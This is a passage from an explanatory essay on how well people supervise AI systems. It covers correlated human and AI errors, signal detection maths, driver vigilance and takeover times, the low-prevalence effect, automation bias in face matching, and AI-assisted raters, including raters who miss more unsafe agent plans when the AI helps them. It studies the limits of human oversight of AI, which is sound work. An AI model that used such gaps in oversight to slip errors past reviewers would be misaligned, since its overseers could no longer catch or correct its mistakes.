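A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Take the easy and hard halves again, but suppose the items that are easy for the reader are hard for the program, and vice versa. Each still misses 21% of items overall, but they both miss the same item only 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%, of the time, compared with 4.4% if their misses were independent. The reader therefore catches 96% of the program's misses.

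The covariance also affects which program is worth buying. Strigini and colleagues point out that a program that is especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it is much worse on most others. Suppose a reader misses 2% of easy cancers and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If a program has the same miss rates, the pair jointly misses 8.0% of all cancers. A program that misses 50% of the easy cancers and 10% of the hard ones misses more on its own (30% overall instead of 21%), but the pair jointly misses only 2.5%.

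The formula assumes that, on any given X-ray, the reader's chance of noticing a cancer does not depend on what the program marked. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this would hold if readers saw the marks while first examining the X-ray. The assumption can also fail when neither influences the other, if a misleading detail in an image leads both to the same mistake. Such details cause more joint errors than shared difficulty alone would explain.

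Software engineers also looked for ways to lower the covariance deliberately. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different development methods, and shows that using different methods reduces simultaneous failures. A human supervisor is a more extreme case of a different method. The covariance between a particular person and a particular vision system may be negative or merely small, and it still has to be measured.

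### Correlated evidence

Right-or-wrong scores ignore how strong each observer's evidence was. Signal detection theory includes that strength and treats the correlation as a correlation between the noise in the two observers' evidence. Glare, for instance, may make both a driver and a camera less sure that the road ahead is clear. The noise correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the two observers' evidence across occasions when the true state of the road is the same. Unlike φ, which is based on whether the decisions were right, ρ describes the evidence before anyone decides.

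Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm prompts a person to check the data. They modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors monitoring partly correlated noisy channels. If somebody could see the full strength of both detectors' evidence and weigh it ideally, the sensitivity of the pair would be:

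d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

When each observer has a d′ of 1, the best way to combine their evidence is to add it. The distance between the noise and signal curves doubles to 2. Independent noise grows only by a factor of √2, because the two errors partly cancel, so the combined d′ is 2/√2, or 1.41. If ρ is 0.5, less of the noise cancels and the combined d′ is 1.15. If signals are present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, one observer would be right 69% of the time, the independent pair 76%, and the correlated pair 72%.

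When observers' noise is correlated, adding more of them improves a group's performance only up to a limit. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, analysed how an ideal group's performance depends on its size, the correlation between its members (ρ) and the spread of their sensitivities. For N equal observers with a d′ of 1, the combined d′² is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so the group's d′ never exceeds 1/√ρ. When ρ is 0.5, this limit is 1.41, the same d′ that two independent observers would achieve.

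*Effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays* reports an experiment in which people watched for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The alarm's information was independent of the person's, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent the information was, the lower the sensitivity of the combined system, and the alarm did not always do more good than harm.

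Correlation usually hurts, but when one observer is weaker than the other, increasing it past a certain point helps. If one observer has a d′ of 2 and the other a d′ of 1, their combined d′ falls from 2.24 when ρ is 0 to 2.00 when ρ is 0.5, where the weaker observer adds nothing. It then rises, returning to 2.24 when ρ is 0.8. The combined d′ is always lowest when ρ equals the ratio of the smaller d′ to the larger, which is one half here.

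Above this ratio, the ideal method gives the weaker observer's evidence a negative weight. That observer's readings then consist mostly of noise that both observers share, so subtracting them reduces the noise in the stronger observer's evidence. In a car, for any given camera reading, the system would be less likely to brake the more strongly the driver suspected an obstacle. Engineers do something similar when they subtract background noise from a microphone, but it is hard to imagine anyone using a supervisor's warnings that way, so the exception has little practical value for supervision.

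An AI also often reports only a label or an alarm, not the strength of its evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity a person could reach with such a yes-or-no aid if the person's noise and the aid's are independent and the person gives the aid the right weight. The table compares their results with the formula for an aid that reports its full evidence.

| d′ of the person and the aid | Full evidence, ρ = 0 | Yes-or-no aid, ρ = 0 | Full evidence, ρ = 0.5 |
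|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

Two observers gain most from working together when they are about equally good. In the last row, the aid is twice as sensitive as the person, and adding the person raises d′ from 2 to only 2.06. If signal and noise are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, accuracy rises from 84.1% to 84.8%. Meyer and Kuchar add that even these gains are probably overestimates, since people and aids often receive correlated information. The pair can also do worse than its better member if the person gives the aid the wrong weight.

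This result is discouraging for anyone supervising a system better than they are, but it assumes that each observer's sensitivity is the same for every item. An AI with a d′ of 2 on ordinary scenes may have a much lower d′ on an overturned lorry, while the driver's d′ hardly changes. The driver would then be better than the AI on exactly the items where the car needs supervision, even if the average over all items makes the driver look unnecessary.

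Correlation and workload also affect how to set the alarm. Sorkin and Woods found that the criterion designers usually choose, the one at which the alarm performs best on its own, is not the best for the alarm and the person together. They also found that designers could improve the whole system considerably by taking the person's workload into account. For example, an alarm can be more sensitive when a person checks its alerts than when it acts alone, as long as the person has time to check them.

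### Uncertainty about the AI's quality

The calculations so far assume that we know how good the AI is. We seldom know this for novel inputs, because measuring it requires many similar cases with known answers. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) examined what a person can safely gain from an AI without this knowledge.

In the basic model, a person wants to predict a number, such as the effect of an experiment. They know how accurate their own predictions are and how the AI's predictions relate to theirs, because they can easily ask an AI for many predictions and compare. They don't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. They want a rule for using the AI that never does worse on average than ignoring it, whatever the AI's true quality, and does better in at least one case.

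If the person knew the AI's quality, almost any new information in its predictions would help, even if their errors were strongly correlated. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe rule exists for a person without that knowledge under two conditions. The AI's predictions must be positively related to the truth by at least some known minimum, and the correlation between the errors must be zero or negative. The rule takes the part of the AI's prediction that cannot be predicted from the person's own and moves the person's answer in that direction, by a step small enough to be safe even if the AI is as poor as the conditions allow.

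The exception about negative weights explains why positive correlation can leave a person unsure how to use the AI's answer. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2 and their noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's. The AI's evidence should get a positive weight if its d′ is above 1 and a negative weight if it is below 1. A person who doesn't know which is true can't tell whether to move towards the AI's answer or away from it. When the correlation is zero or negative, an AI with any ability should get a positive weight, so the person should always move towards its answer.

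Positive correlation does not rule out a safe gain, but it makes one harder to guarantee. Byun and Wilder prove that moving towards the AI's answer is safe only if:

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's predictions that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance the two sets of errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance the AI's predictions might have with the truth. If δ is 0.8 and a quarter of the variance in the person's predictions is noise, γ must be below 0.20. For a better forecaster, with 5% noise, γ must be below 0.04. The largest gain the person can be sure of grows with the square of the margin between the two sides of the inequality, so halving the margin cuts the gain to a quarter.

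A good forecaster can therefore gain less from an AI with correlated errors. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the safe rule helped only when the person's predictions were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move from complementing people towards replacing them, since the case for using the AI then depends mostly on the person being a weak forecaster.

In their model, the person decides and the AI advises, whereas a supervised car acts unless the driver intervenes. They also extend the model to a yes-or-no choice, in which the AI overturns the person's decision only if its evidence would suffice even in the worst case. A supervisor who doesn't know how good the AI is on unfamiliar inputs faces much the same problem when deciding whether to trust the AI or their own judgment.

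Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in forecasting, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between people's errors and the model's was 0.963. On 43 social science experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, it was 0.216. (These are correlations between the sizes and directions of numerical errors, so they aren't directly comparable with φ.)

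The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters were. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasters who both stay near 50% will both be far too low if the answer is yes and far too high if it is no, so their errors will correlate strongly even if their reasoning has nothing in common. The effect of adding the model's forecasts is clearer. Correcting the people's forecasts for systematic bias cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts by the safe rule left it at 0.154. In the social science experiments, where the correlation was lower, the rule reduced the error slightly, from 0.00524 to 0.00510.

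The researchers also tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to predict and correct human mistakes raised the ForecastBench correlation to 0.995. Asking it to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the social science experiments, the only negative correlation among the twelve combinations of instructions and task. That instruction also produced the lowest combined error on those experiments, 0.00490, even though the model's own predictions became less accurate.

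## What happens to the supervisor when the AI's failure is itself the surprise?

The catch rate is only an upper limit for someone monitoring a moving car, because they may not be looking when the AI fails. Live monitoring can also add a correlation that experiments with photographs would not reveal. Even if a person and a camera system err independently on still images, the person might be least ready to help when the system fails.

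The AI's failure can surprise the supervisor because novelty affects both of them. A strange scene that causes the AI to fail may also surprise the driver, who then has to work out what is happening, as Landman's pilots did in the unexpected stall. A reliable system's failures also usually come after a long period in which the supervisor had nothing to correct.

Suppose a tenth of all scenes are novel. The AI makes a serious error in 2% of the novel scenes and 0.1% of the familiar ones, and the driver would correct an error in 30% of novel scenes and 60% of familiar ones. Averaged over all scenes, the driver would correct an error 57% of the time. But 69% of the errors occur in novel scenes, so the driver corrects only 39% of them. A company that tested its drivers by staging errors at random moments would overestimate how often they correct real ones.

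The correlation could also help the driver. Drivers who look up whenever the road gets complicated will be watching during more failures than you would expect from their average attention, as long as they can see the difficulty coming.

### The three steps of a rescue

To rescue a car from its AI's error, a supervisor has to be looking, recognise the error, and act in time. The chance of a rescue is the product of three probabilities:

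rescue rate = (chance of looking) × (chance of recognising the error, if looking) × (chance of acting in time, if the error is recognised)

If these probabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the supervisor rescues the car from 34% of the AI's errors. Raising recognition from 0.8 to 1 would increase this only to 42%.

Error correlation still matters because it affects the middle step. In the earlier example, raising φ from 0 to 0.2 cut the catch rate from 80% to 56%. With the other two steps unchanged, that would cut the rescue rate from 34% to 24%.

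All three probabilities have to be for the moments when the AI fails. People in the image experiments were waiting for the next picture, so their recognition rates are probably too high for a driver two hours into a quiet journey.

### Looking

Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, since the 1940s, starting with radar operators. They have repeatedly found that people detect fewer events as time passes. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, report that most of this decline happens in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

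Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, comes close to the conditions that produce this decline, because the driver has little to do and rarely needs to correct the car. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one such car whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to four hours on a motorway. They describe two possible causes of the decline. Concentrating on an undemanding task may be tiring, or the driver's mind may wander to something more interesting. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* also lists a low rate of critical events among the causes, and describes drivers in this state as likely to turn to other activities.

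Drivers using partial automation generally respond to emergencies more slowly than people driving manually, and more slowly the longer they have been driving. In one experiment with 184 people, drivers felt less engaged after a 35-minute drive than before it, and the drop was larger among those who had used automation.

These studies may understate the problem. Of the twenty that McWilliams and Ward list, eighteen took place in simulators, and none used a drive longer than an hour. One fitted 15 critical events into 40 minutes, which gives people far more reason to keep watching than a car that needs help every few hours. McWilliams and Ward also left out studies that let drivers do other things, although drivers are more likely to use their phones when the car is partly driving itself. We can't tell from this evidence how often a driver is looking when a real system fails, so the 70% in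 the example is an assumption.

### Recognising a rare error

People miss many rarely occurring things even when they are looking for them. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

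For a supervisor, the AI's errors are rare targets, and they become rarer as the AI improves. Suppose a supervisor checking 10,000 outputs misses 16% of errors when the AI makes 1,000 of them and 30% when it makes 100. As the AI improves from 1,000 errors to 100, the number that get past the supervisor falls from 160 to 30. The better AI is still safer overall, but uncaught errors fall only about fivefold while total errors fall tenfold.

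Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity has the same effect on experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

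| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The cancers were visible. Of the 15 that the radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

Evans and colleagues explain the effect mainly as a shift to a stricter criterion, which would also reduce false alarms. The figures fit this explanation, though the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. They also imply that d′ was lower in the clinic (about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory), so a stricter criterion may not fully explain the effect. Kunar describes another likely cause, that people give up sooner when searching for rare targets. Besides the number of cancers, the settings differed in that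 the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

Rarity seems to affect drivers as well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which drivers were less likely to notice hazards when these became rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas the targets in vigilance experiments come and go. An obstacle on a motorway is more like those targets, so drivers have a disadvantage that radiologists do not.

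A supervisor may also have to notice that a system has become less reliable in general, for instance because a camera lens is dirty. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. In their study, 60 people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an automatic aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during practice. The aid's accuracy then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and people pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

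After 100 screens, a typical person had a 50% chance of having reported a problem if the 90% aid's accuracy had fallen by about 4.6 points, or the 75% aid's by 2.5 points. This looks like complacency, in which people check a system less because it has usually been right, but people were also more likely to report a decline in the less reliable aid when nothing had changed. The fitted model implies that a typical person would do so in 31% of cases with the 75% aid, compared with 9% for the 90% aid.

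If we treat a 5-point fall as the signal, d′ is about 1.0 for the less reliable aid and 1.5 for the more reliable one. People with the better aid therefore had a stricter criterion but were no worse at telling a real decline from bad luck. They may have been better at it because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth. Unlike most supervisors, participants in this experiment checked every output and knew that the aid might get worse.

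In Kunar's own experiments, a person and an AI look for the same rare thing. In one, twenty students with brief training searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. When there was a cancer, a computer aid drew a red box around it 60% of the time, marked the wrong place 20% of the time, and marked nothing 20% of the time. In half of the experiment, the students saw the aid's mark with the mammogram. In the other half, they answered before seeing the mark and could then change their answer.

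Overall, the students missed 29% of the cancers when the mark appeared at once and 21% when it came later. When the aid was right, they missed only 6% with the immediate mark and 11% with the delayed one. They missed cancers most often when the aid had not marked them. Delaying the aid helped when its mark was in the wrong place, but made no significant difference when it marked nothing. A misplaced mark at least prompts the person to look at the image again, while an unmarked image seems to confirm that nothing is there.

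The students were not radiologists, and cancers were much more common than in real screening. The result still suggests that people have the most trouble with errors in which the AI does nothing, as when a car fails to detect a lorry.

### Acting in time

Researchers have measured the last step more thoroughly than the other two. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from the event itself if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 68 miles an hour travels about 83 metres.

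Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments, partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one study, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown in another took nearly 20. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more informative.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
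|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 seconds faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |

The first row shows that drivers were a full second slower at their first takeover in the experiment. This matters a great deal for real supervision because someone whose car almost never fails is always in that first-time position, so averaging over many takeovers makes them look faster than they are. Part of the improvement may come from practice with one particular scenario, in which case a driver who has dealt with one failure could be slow again when a different one occurs.

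Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they start to steer or brake. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an experiment in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, or about seven seconds in all.

In a silent failure, the system gives no warning, often because it has not detected the problem. The driver has to notice the failure without help, so silence affects all three steps. The 0.58 seconds in the table probably understates the effect of silence, because average response times leave out drivers who never responded and experimenters usually stage events that are hard to overlook. Across all the studies, drivers averaged 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 seconds with one, but the two groups of studies are not directly comparable. Those without a request mostly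 used systems that require the driver to watch the road, whereas those with one often let the driver read or play a game.

*Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues) found few studies that tested silent failures directly. In one of them, by Merat and others, the automation switched itself off after the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to drive steadily again. These times are much longer than the average takeover because the experiment deliberately combined a silent failure with an inattentive driver. The combination is realistic, since inattentive drivers are the most likely to miss a silent failure.

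Another study, by Strand and others, compared complete failures of a system that controlled only the car's speed with failures of one that also steered. Significantly more drivers using the more capable system reached a point where they could no longer avoid a crash.

A warning is little use if it comes too late for the supervisor to act. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. Both cars prompted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. A driver with the average response time of 2.72 seconds would have been out of the lane for about two seconds before responding.

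Some evidence suggests that drivers are faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, one of which reported 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers. Drivers in those cases took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the mostly simulator-based studies. If they were trained test drivers, ordinary owners would probably be slower.

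### Warning time, shorter shifts and planted errors

An early warning helps with all three steps, because it makes the driver look, alerts them that something is wrong, and gives them longer to act. Drivers respond more slowly when they have more warning, but they keep most of the extra time. McDonald and colleagues estimate that each additional second of warning delays the response by about 0.27 seconds. Extending a warning from five seconds to ten would delay the response by about 1.4 seconds and leave the driver about 3.6 more seconds to complete the manoeuvre.

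Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found this too short for many drivers, and report suggested warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they compared, the suggested time exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. But drivers who see nothing wrong may take a very early warning for a false alarm. The review recommends adjusting the warning time to the driver and the situation, which requires the car to predict how long that driver will need.

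Warnings cannot help with failures that the system does not detect. Suppose a car warns its driver of three-quarters of its failures, and the driver rescues it from 90% of those but only 34% of the ones that come without warning. The driver then rescues the car from 76% of all failures, but silent failures make up 69% of the rest. Better warnings would not prevent those unless the system also learned to detect more of its own failures.

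The evidence for shorter shifts is indirect. If vigilance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes, a supervisor who takes a break every hour will still be less vigilant for three-quarters of each hour. Shifts would have to be very short to avoid this, which may be possible in a control room but hardly for somebody driving alone. Shorter shifts would also leave the AI's errors as rare as before, so even a rested supervisor might still need too much evidence to accept that one was happening.

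Planting test errors makes errors less rare for the supervisor. Airport security does something similar, with software that inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues note that many other remedies have failed to reduce the effect of rarity, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they have not looked at.

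In their own experiments, students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary trials, compared with 68.0% without the extra trials. False alarms did not increase significantly. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not search more of each picture. Because they looked at these shapes earlier, they failed to look at the target in 12.5% of cases instead of 17.8%. A further experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback after each one is not essential.

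In a car, an unnecessary takeover request is probably the closest safe equivalent of a planted error. The German testing company DEKRA tried this with people who were reading or answering e-mails while a car drove itself. According to DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, the share of time they spent watching traffic rose by about ten percent after a request, whether or not the request was necessary. But drivers might learn to ignore requests if unnecessary ones are frequent.

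Planted errors have a more serious limitation when the failures are novel. In another of Becker's experiments, all the planted targets were the same letter. People became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other target letter, although they knew that both could appear. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, planting some guns and knives did help people find different guns and knives, so a supervisor might learn to catch new examples of a familiar kind of error. But engineers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and Becker's result suggests that this would not help a supervisor notice other kinds.

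## Do supervisors catch the AI errors they are able to catch?

People who review finished outputs, such as radiologists and passport officers, avoid most of the problems that drivers face, because they can look at every case and usually have time to think before acting. But in experiments, reviewers fail to correct many AI errors on cases they would have judged correctly on their own, because seeing the AI's answer changes what they decide.

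### How far to follow an aid

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) shows why even an ideal reviewer would sometimes give up a correct judgement. An aid first gives a yes-or-no answer. The person then examines the evidence, using a lenient criterion if the aid said yes and a strict one if it said no. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the best criterion (β, the likelihood ratio needed to say yes) equals the odds against a signal given the aid's answer.

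Suppose signals are present half the time, the aid is right 93% of the time, and the person has a d′ of 2. When the aid's answer is yes, β is about 0.08 (7/93), so the person should agree unless the evidence against a signal is strong. When the aid's answer is no, β is about 13 (93/7), so the person should answer yes only if the evidence for a signal is strong. If the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the results are as follows.

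| What the person does | Aid's errors corrected | Aid's correct answers overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the aid | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Uses the ideal criteria | 38% | 1% | 95% |

The ideal reviewer corrects 38% of the aid's errors, even though the same person would get 84% of those cases right alone. Overriding the aid more often would lower overall accuracy, because the aid is right so often that most disagreements are the person's mistake. A low correction rate is therefore not a failure if the reviewer gains enough accuracy in return. The reviewer should override more readily, however, if missing an AI error is much more harmful than overriding a correct answer.

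*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether pictures made of random dots contained slightly more orange or more blue. In half of the test, an aid gave its answer before each picture appeared. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every picture whether their own answer was correct.

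They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but copying the aid every time would have given them 93%. The computer generated the aid's evidence at random around the true colour, regardless of the details of the picture, so the aid's errors were independent of the person's, and shared errors don't explain the shortfall. The low error correlation gave these people an opportunity that they mostly failed to use.

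Participants applied different criteria after different answers from the aid, but the gap between the criteria was only about half as wide as it should have been. Someone who copies the aid on some trials and ignores it on others would produce a similar gap, so this does not prove that people set criteria the way the model describes. Bartlett and McCarley therefore compared people's sensitivity with the predictions of seven strategies. The closest was probability matching, in which a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it at random 93% of the time. People did better than if they had settled each disagreement by flipping a coin, but worse than if they had used the ideal criteria. Probability matching also does not fully describe what people did, because it implies a much wider gap between the criteria than they showed.

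In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number. Someone who weighted this number ideally would have reached a d′ about 1 higher than the participants did. But people who saw the number gained no more from the aid than people who saw only a colour, so they apparently made little use of it.

People waste more of an aid's help when the aid is more accurate. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared people with an ideal observer, using aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 60% aid did not improve people's performance, but they used it almost ideally, because an ideal observer would also give it little weight. They gave the better aids too little weight, so they fell much further short of the ideal observer's performance.

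People fell even further short of the ideal in the more realistic search task in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), so the results do not seem to come from the artificial dot task. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an automated aid did.

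### Face matching

Passport officers do this kind of supervision when they have to approve or overrule the decisions of face-recognition software, as some may. In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's (2024) *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people decided whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone, and another 40 after seeing the answer of a simulated face-recognition system that they knew was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's 95%.

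The system was wrong on two of the 40 pairs, and the average person who saw its answers was wrong on about three and a half. People must therefore have overturned at least about one and a half of its correct answers on average, even if they all missed both of its errors. Carragher and Hancock had found in five earlier experiments that people both missed errors and overturned correct answers.

People who said they trusted the system improved more than those who did not (a median of 10 percentage points versus 6.25), but neither group reached 95%. Before the assisted half, 127 of the 160 participants predicted that they would score below 95% with the system's help. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would reject correct answers. A few participants scored 100%, so it was possible to correct both errors without adding new ones.

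These results do not show whether people had the right answer before they saw the system's wrong one. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged pairs of faces before and after seeing the decision of a simulated system, which was right 92.3% of the time. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

The system's help raised overall accuracy at all three viewing times, and raised it most when time was short. But when the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, even after ten seconds of viewing. Some people had therefore judged a pair correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer, letting through an error they were able to catch.

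People find it hard to stop following a displayed answer. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier study in which labels from a fictitious algorithm swayed people who had been told to ignore them. They also mention an experiment in which people made mistakes even though they could see the answers of a system that was right every time.

Neither face-matching experiment measures how often people and a real system fail on the same faces. To get enough errors to study, the researchers reversed some of a real network's correct answers, choosing the pairs on which it had come closest to a mistake. Each person also saw only a few such errors. At a real border, nearly all travellers are who they claim to be, so mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that an aid can help people notice rare mismatches but can also bias their judgements.

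Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at checking AI output. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examined a system that screens passport applications for fraud by listing similar faces from a large database for a person to check. People made errors on more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. However, some specialist facial examiners, who have much more training, reliably outperform novices.

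### Judging text with an AI's help

Shi and colleagues, who measured error correlation on text instead of images, also tested how AI help affected human raters. Without help, committees of three raters were about as accurate as Sonnet, and their errors correlated less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other.

Other raters judged the same items with one of two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply pick the answer it was most confident in. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the ones it was confident about. The rater answered the rest and could edit everything.

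The table compares each group with the model that helped it. The last two rows can be worked out from the study's other figures.

| | Sonnet: no help | Sonnet: three suggestions | Gemini: no help | Gemini: smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human right when the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Human wrong when the AI was right | 24% | 16% | 22% | 11% |
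| Error correlation (φ) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

With help, raters' catch rate fell from about 36% to about 21%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better on the items the AI had right and worse on those it had wrong. Without help, people had been a better check than a second model because their errors were less correlated with the AI's. With help, their errors were at least as correlated with the AI's as the two models' errors were with each other (0.60).

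An ideal reviewer also corrects fewer errors after seeing a good aid's answer, but gains accuracy by doing so. The raters who saw three suggestions gained none. Treating an AI error as the signal shows how the two kinds of help may have differed. With smaller questions, d′ for AI errors stayed about the same (0.41 without help and 0.45 with it), so those raters mainly became more reluctant to disagree. With three suggestions, d′ fell from 0.38 to 0.16, so those raters also became worse at telling Sonnet's wrong answers from its right ones. (These values are rough, since a rater can disagree with a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.)

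The AI output that raters saw helps explain both results. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of forming their own. When raters saw three suggestions, they often passed over a correct one. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of detecting lies, and 16% in a test of judging which reply a person had preferred. They could not see which suggestion was Sonnet's favourite, so they were not simply deferring to it. Perhaps the justification for Sonnet's favourite was the most persuasive, or the same features of the text misled both Sonnet and the raters.

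The loss matters most where a missed error is dangerous. When raters judged detailed plans for an AI agent, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with three suggestions and 84.9% with smaller questions. But help made them more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that it made them less willing to call a plan unsafe. The effect of help also varied widely between kinds of item, which overall averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently.

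The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused these changes. The raters joined separate studies, and there is no record that the researchers assigned them at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help. On two sets of factual questions, Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when working alone but not when helping raters, so their advice sometimes differed from the answers used in the comparison. On one of these sets, raters who saw three suggestions were 26 points less accurate than those without help.

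The results also depended heavily on small choices in handling the data. At first, the researchers' software discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers to the culture questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format. Until the researchers corrected this error, one kind of help looked much better than it was.

Automatic rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's could in principle recover the lost corrections, but the ones the researchers tried did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Such rules depend on estimating when the human or the AI is likely to be wrong, and confidence was a poor guide for both. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the human committees, agreement among members was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time.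 Raters who had worked through the smaller questions also reported more confidence, so the rules chose their answers more often.

### Counting shared evidence twice

People may also misuse an AI's answer because they misjudge how much new information it adds. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has read the same test agrees. If the doctor treats this agreement as independent confirmation, they count the test twice. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating sources as independent when they share evidence.

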